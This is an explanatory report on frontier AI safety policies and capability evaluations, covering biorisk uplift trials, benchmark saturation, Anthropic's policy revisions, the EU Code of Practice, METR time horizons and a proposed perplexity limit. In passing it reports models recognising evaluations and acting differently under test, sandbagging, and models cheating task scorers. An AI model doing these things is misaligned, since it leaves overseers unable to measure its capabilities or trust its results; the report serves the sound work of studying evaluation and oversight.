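The leading AI companies already use capability tests to decide what precautions a model needs, under safety policies they wrote themselves. Each policy describes a dangerous capability in words. The company tests its models for that capability and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it, such as filters that block harmful requests or tighter security against theft. Unlike the numerical limits on nuclear tests and car emissions, this threshold is a written description, so the company has to judge whether a set of test results satisfies it.

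The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Version in use in late 2026 | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability thresholds for weapons, misaligned systems and automated research |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
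| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical capability levels, with tracked capability levels added in April |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and runs "early-warning" evaluations.

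At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest revision, calls it an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

### One biological threshold and its tests

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar. Evaluators can't test this directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so they use several proxies, which range from quick and indirect to slow and fairly realistic.

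Question sets are the easiest tests to run. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of biorisk knowledge, laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. (A system card is a company's report on its tests of a model.) *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. Question sets are quick to repeat, and different testers get nearly the same score for the same model, but answering a question about a failed experiment is much easier than getting the experiment to work.

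In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, often with its safeguards removed, and judge whether its help would make a real difference. Because they can follow up vague answers, this method is probably more valid than a question set. It probably also produces less agreement, since two specialists may disagree about how much a given answer would help a novice.

The most realistic method is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using the model. According to the system card, the plans scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with it, about 2.5 times as high.

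Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

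The two trials used different models and measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. They fit the plausible idea that a model helps novices more with written work than with lab work. If so, a company that relies on written tests will tend to overestimate the danger that novices pose to the public. This error could shrink as models get better at guiding people through practical work.

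Trials also take too long to inform most releases. Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after the experiment, by which time companies had released newer models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a faster outside assessment. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the public release. It found mixed changes in biological ability since earlier models, without a distinct jump. It also found that an early version with some filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. A laboratory trial would have finished too late to prompt this change.

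### Ruling out a capability and showing that it is present

A novice-uplift trial with no significant difference does not show that a model is safe. Hong and colleagues' reported completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few completions, a standard calculation puts the true ratio of the two rates between about 0.2 and 2.8. The researchers' pooled estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent both with the models giving no help and with their more than doubling a novice's chances.

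Ruling out a capability requires a different test from showing that it is present. An easy test is best for ruling it out, because a model that could guide a novice through the work would almost certainly pass. Suppose 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a question set, and a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops from 50% to about 5%, but if it passes, the probability rises only to about 62%. Once 98% of harmless models pass too, the probability stays at 50% whatever the result.

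A safety policy must also settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Safeguards become stronger if the company has to rule out a dangerous capability, but stay as they are if someone has to show that the capability is present. Requiring the company to rule it out produces more false alarms but fewer misses. American seismologists accepted a similar trade-off when they made only half the correction their data suggested. A false alarm is less serious here because it costs a company money and annoys some customers, but doesn't lead to an accusation of breaking a treaty.

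Anthropic followed the first rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include stronger security for the model itself and filters that screen conversations for help with weapons. The company had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI did the same two months later with *ChatGPT agent*, treating the product as High in biology although the company did "not have definitive evidence" of the capability. The *GPT-5 System Card* repeated this treatment for OpenAI's next main model.

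Companies have since made the precaution routine. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports a High rating in biology for both GPT-6.2 models released in November. A company must now decide whether these models have reached the next threshold, which concerns new weapons, but it no longer needs to settle the argument about novices.

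In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a dangerous capability to believing that its model had it. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI immediately placed Astra under its strictest security and monitoring. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company believed that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

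That was strong evidence, because a tester can carry out a real cyberattack on a test machine. No one can do the equivalent with a biological weapon, so biological capability will probably remain in the "cannot rule out" category for longer. Even cybersecurity assessments still required some judgement. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is that a model can develop working attacks of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The company did not define "many", and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system.

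### When every model passes

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt many AI benchmarks, even if no company misuses them. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, so in most cases a reader could not tell a real difference between two models from luck. The review also found that many benchmarks were meant to measure abilities that are vaguely defined or disputed. The tests in safety policies are a different and smaller group, but they should meet the same standards.

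Once models score at or near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into attacks. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The new test addresses both problems for a while, but OpenAI can use it to compare a new model with an older one only by running both on it, as it did with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new test is also small, and its questions will become outdated in the same way.

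For harder biological thresholds, evaluators are trying material that no model can have seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a scientist's blog post, describes one new test, Bio-Probe, which asks a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. It uses 21 results from seven academics. If each result were a single yes-or-no question and a model got 15 right, or 71%, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 86%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and a test this small could not support a firm threshold.

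The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 became outdated especially fast. It puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where the model has to work out the rules. It does not measure a dangerous capability, but its results are public and its organisers check them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

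Eight months is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law. Astra's two scores are as much of a problem, because the same model got 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A law that attached duties to any standard score above 75% would have covered Fable and exempted Astra, even though Astra solved every task on the adapted setup. A regulator could require the standard setup to treat companies alike, but would need the adapted one to learn what a model can do for a determined user.

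Companies do not always do elicitation well, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities in a test. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, found 12 policies with rules for their own revision but only 7 that dealt with elicitation.

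Better elicitation and repeated testing do not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for this behaviour.

Car regulators faced a cruder version of this problem when Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, and they responded by testing cars on the road. AI companies can likewise base tests on ordinary use, and OpenAI's system card includes simulations based on its own internal coding work. Such tests are useful for learning how a model behaves from day to day, but less useful for measuring capabilities it would rarely use, such as designing a weapon.

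### Anthropic's revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The changelog gives reasons for most of the changes, so readers can distinguish new definitions and tests from new promises.

Several revisions made the definitions clearer. The first version used "AI Safety Level" for both models and safeguards, and the second, in October 2024, used it only for safeguards. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead.

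That definition also fixes the baseline at what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. This is a sensible precaution, because if each new model were compared with the one before it, every increase might look small while the total became very large.

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. A February 2026 version of the policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April the company chose the first meaning. In the company's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At double the rate of progress, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

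A further change in July shows how hard it is to distinguish clarifying a threshold from loosening it. Anthropic decided that the threshold requires twice the rate of progress expected without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained rate in the past. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI raises it back to 9. AI has then doubled the rate, because each year brings two years' worth of progress (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic argued, coherently, that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wanted to catch the start of runaway acceleration. Still, the revision excludes a situation that a reader could reasonably have thought the earlier wording covered.

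Anthropic's changes to its tests mostly replaced fixed instructions with general aims. Its 2023 policy named particular evaluations, required testing every three months and set a buffer so that the company would catch a model well before it became dangerous. The buffer allowed for a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure, because its methods could not predict so precisely how models would improve. The policy now required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the threshold, instead of requiring the model to pass named tests.

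The company's review of the policy's first year supports this change in one respect. Evaluators had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, then found that the policy could be read as forbidding this without a formal amendment. Export officials had a similar problem when Congress wrote MTOPS into law. But a general aim is harder to check than a named test, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgement more. The company also admitted in the review that one round of evaluations was three days late, which outsiders could recognise as a lapse only because the policy set a numerical deadline.

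The commitments that companies have changed are the most disputed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it announced that Claude Opus 4 met the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained on LessWrong that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it applied. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came much more from many people getting round the filters than from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

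The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that an honest policy is better than commitments the company would not keep, but warns that other companies might use the change to weaken their own commitments.

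The same rewrite added Risk Reports every three to six months and requires outside review of them in some cases. It replaced a firm promise about safeguards with more information about risk. For anyone who relied on the old promise, this changed how strict the policy was, regardless of its effect on the quality of the measure.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must establish about automated research. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it liked. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Its automated-research threshold applies if the company determines that its models could replace all of its researchers at up to five times their cost, or that progress has dramatically accelerated. The burden has moved from showing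 that models lack a capability towards showing that they have it. The policy partly makes up for this with a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

In November Anthropic decided that it had met the acceleration test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the policy allows the company to count progress it expects. Acting on a forecast gives the company more time to prepare safeguards. But the policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports only when they cover a model that crosses the threshold, and it leaves unclear whether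 a forecast about future models would also trigger that review.

OpenAI has not changed its written thresholds since April 2025, and it improvised when a model reached one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted that month, objected that the company had not specified how it would respond to Critical capability. The framework lacked this most important part, so its stable text gave less guidance than it seemed to. When Astra reached a threshold, OpenAI worked out the safeguards over several weeks while it delayed parts of the model's development. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

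### Legal weight under the EU Code of Practice

A company can abandon a voluntary threshold whenever it likes. The EU's AI Act limits this freedom for models classified as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but does not name any tests. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

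The Code takes over the structure of the companies' policies:

1. The company writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. For each main risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, it defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. It evaluates the model, with enough elicitation to match what realistic misusers could achieve, and guards against models that underperform on purpose.
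4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.
5. It reports the results to the AI Office when it puts the model on the market.

Under the Code's safety margin, a company is expected to act before its tests reach the tier, in case they underestimate a model's capabilities. The margin therefore works in the opposite direction from the conformity factors for diesel cars. The Code does not set a number for the margin, so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether it was large enough.

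Because providers must include an unreached tier in their frameworks, they have to write a new one when a model passes the highest tier. Anthropic and OpenAI in effect did this when they shifted their focus from novices to new weapons. Companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year and record how and why they changed them. California similarly requires large frontier developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks.

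These rules require a company to explain a revision but don't prevent it from loosening a threshold. They apply to the document the company submits, which may differ from its public policy. Anthropic's policy mentions separate compliance documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own, so the company can remove a promise from one document and keep it in the other. The AI Office can compare a company's successive frameworks with each other and with those of its rivals. The Commission can also use its new power to evaluate models when checking a company's claim that a model is still below a tier.

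## METR's time horizon: a measure revised in public

Companies' safety policies describe dangerous capabilities in words, but the nonprofit evaluator METR reports a model's ability as an amount of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person, so the horizon does not measure how long it works on its own.

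### From human timings to a horizon

The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes.
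2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

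Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side, called the log odds, is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

Suppose a model succeeds on 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of 256-minute tasks. Its log odds of success are about 1.2 and −1.2, so the curve crosses zero, which means 50% success, halfway between the two lengths. On a logarithmic scale that is 64 minutes, two doublings from each. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes.

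The even chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The enlarged task set of January 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. It found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then one of the best, had a horizon of about an hour.

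In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. It remeasured 14 of its 33 models and published old and new values side by side. Five of them, in minutes with 95% intervals, are:

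| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Published figures went out of date within weeks. In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, used Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes as its example. By the end of the month, METR had revised the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

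To separate the causes, METR ran the old tasks on both the old and the new software. Two of five models did significantly better on the old software, but METR attributed most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance.

The revision lowered older models' time horizons and raised newer ones', which made progress look faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024. The starting year mattered even more than the revision, since the revised figures imply sevenfold growth a year from 2023 but seventeenfold from 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

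METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, but thought the better test was worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

Chemists dealt with such a change in the HbA1c test by publishing a conversion rule. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the old and new horizons of seven models. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line relating the logarithms of the old and new values would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold gap between two models becomes a sixteenfold gap. A conversion formula could account for this, but seven models are too few to establish one. Costa estimates that reliably detecting even a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models. METR could not easily supply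 more, partly because developers had already withdrawn some of the older ones.

Most new values fell within the old intervals. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than independent tests would provide.

### Too few tasks that models fail

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The tasks and the models' answers stayed the same. Recent models' horizons were more sensitive to how the curve was fitted because those models already solved most of the tasks.

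To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, therefore had a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still regards it as evidence that progress was much faster than she had predicted in January.

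In May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. It replaced them in November with a set that includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The difference between that and the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 reflects both real progress and the change of test. The report's full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

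### How long does a task take a person?

The horizon can be no more accurate than the human timings behind it. METR typically has about four human attempts at each task, and people differ greatly in speed. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged set and used an expert's estimate instead. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

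*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results with these uncertainties included, which widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some people fail to finish is longer than it appears from the successful attempts alone.

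The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and the growth rate could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

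METR expects an error in the other direction because the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than an expert would on similar work in an ordinary job. METR therefore advises readers to picture a new employee or a freelancer. That description is fair, but it means "skilled-human time" depends on how well the human knows the project.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

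METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that no program can score. The tasks therefore do not support the conclusion that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many readers draw that conclusion from the rising line.

METR agrees. It found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic check. It also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

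Recent evidence from real workplaces supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios overstate the flaws in METR's test because Naam used horizons extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks instead of METR's direct measurements, but the extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

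The November tasks partly answer this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are more valid measures because they are closer to real research, but they need experts rather than automatic scoring, so scorers will probably agree less.

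### Order or ratio?

Ordinal measures, such as thermoscope readings, show only an order. On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none of the property, so one thing can be twice another. Working hours form a ratio scale, but a model with a ten-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks in hours, and a model's ability may not rise in proportion. If it did, the gain between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, released two and a half months apart, would exceed all previous progress in AI, because the horizon rose from about five hours to twelve. In METR's trend, each doubling is instead an equal step, which is more plausible but also needs evidence.

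Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve relating a task's length to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results more accurately than METR's method on tasks left out of the fitting. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, its estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

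The January revision also suggests that the ranking of models is more stable than the ratios between their time horizons. All seven models with both old and new values in METR's comparison stayed in the same order, but the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of GPT-4's 1106 version rose from 16 to 59.

In response to doubts about its trend, METR says that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty well over the task set as a whole. However, a regular trend in hours cannot show that each doubling is an equal gain in ability.

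A measure used for a threshold only has to rank models by ability, provided that the tasks that define the threshold stay the same. Regulators need more than a ranking to set a safety margin or predict when a model will cross the threshold. A margin of "half the limit" would mean a large gap in ability on one part of METR's scale and a small one on another.

### A proposal to halt at two months

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration of progress that lasts several months. One critic thinks this threshold would come too late and that nobody could measure it. The critic proposes halting when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts, but concedes that the figure is somewhat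 arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

Even a figure as concrete as two months is ambiguous. METR measures time spent working, and two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, but two calendar months contain about 1,460. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will pass 350 hours in about 13 months and 1,460 in about 21.

METR's past revisions would not have triggered the rule, because no model was near the limit, but similar revisions could change the date of the halt. At the current rate of growth, a 55% upward revision like GPT-5's in January would bring the date forward by a little over two months. A 20% downward revision like the one in March would delay it by about five weeks. Even if all the human timings were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months either way. Rapid growth makes the date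 of a halt much less uncertain than the horizon, which is a good argument for the proposal.

A limit close to current models' time horizons would have been harder to work with. The January revision moved GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so a three-hour limit would have required OpenAI to halt even though the model had not changed. A five-minute limit would have had the opposite effect on GPT-4, since the revision moved both remeasured versions from above five minutes to below four. In March, METR's correction to its statistics could have allowed a company whose model was 10% over the limit to resume work.

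By November, a rule that named the January task set would have relied on a test that could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If the rule had instead referred to METR's latest figure, it would have switched to the new tasks automatically, without anyone deciding whether the limit was still as strict.

The tests may also be unable to measure a horizon as long as two months, or about 350 working hours. To locate a 50% point at 350 hours, METR would need tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that models fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, timing 50 tasks of 350 hours would take 35,000 hours and cost about $11 million. Each task would also take a person two months, and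 in that time the horizon would complete more than half a doubling. METR could use expert time estimates instead, as it did for most of its long tasks in January, but a company's permission to continue would then depend on guesses.

Suitable tasks of that length are also scarce. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. If a program must also be able to check the result, few two-month research projects qualify. Nguyen and Fithian add that beyond the present range, difficulty may rise faster or more slowly with length, so METR cannot safely extend the curve from shorter tasks.

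If METR extended it anyway, the rule would have to say which part of the interval counts. The top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval was 5.5 times the central estimate. With an interval that wide, a rule that used the top would require a halt about nine months before one that used the central estimate. Companies face the same choice between ruling out a dangerous capability and showing that it is present. A rule that leaves this choice open invites a dispute over whether a model has triggered the halt.

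The independent body would need access to models still in development. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, does not cover all of them, and usually needs at least one to two weeks per model. The body's testers would also have to check for weak elicitation and sandbagging.

A rule for halting could avoid using hours. The independent body could select a set of research projects, keep them secret, and require a halt when a model completes half of them to an agreed standard. This rule would need only an ordering, not human timings, but expert judges would have to agree on what counts as success, and the body would need a way to match the difficulty of any replacement projects to that of the originals.

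## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

A limit on pretraining loss would not need human timings or expert judges. Pretraining loss is a model's average error, after its first training stage, in predicting the next piece of text, and it falls as models improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity is loss on another scale. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

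Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves. He supports this with OpenAI's loss figures, although publishing them lets competitors see where the company stands. Pretraining loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that was producing new mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and to recognise more often when they are being tested.

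Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be set or when it should start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

### From probabilities to perplexity

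A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a confident correct prediction has a surprisal near zero. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines the loss as the average surprisal over a text. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T

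perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.69 and 1.39, the loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This loss is equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

If OpenAI also uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.14, down from 2.69 for GPT-3.5. A loss of 0.69, in the middle of the range that worries Pachocki, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. A model with that loss would predict the next token about as well as a person predicts a coin toss, although it chooses among many thousands of tokens.

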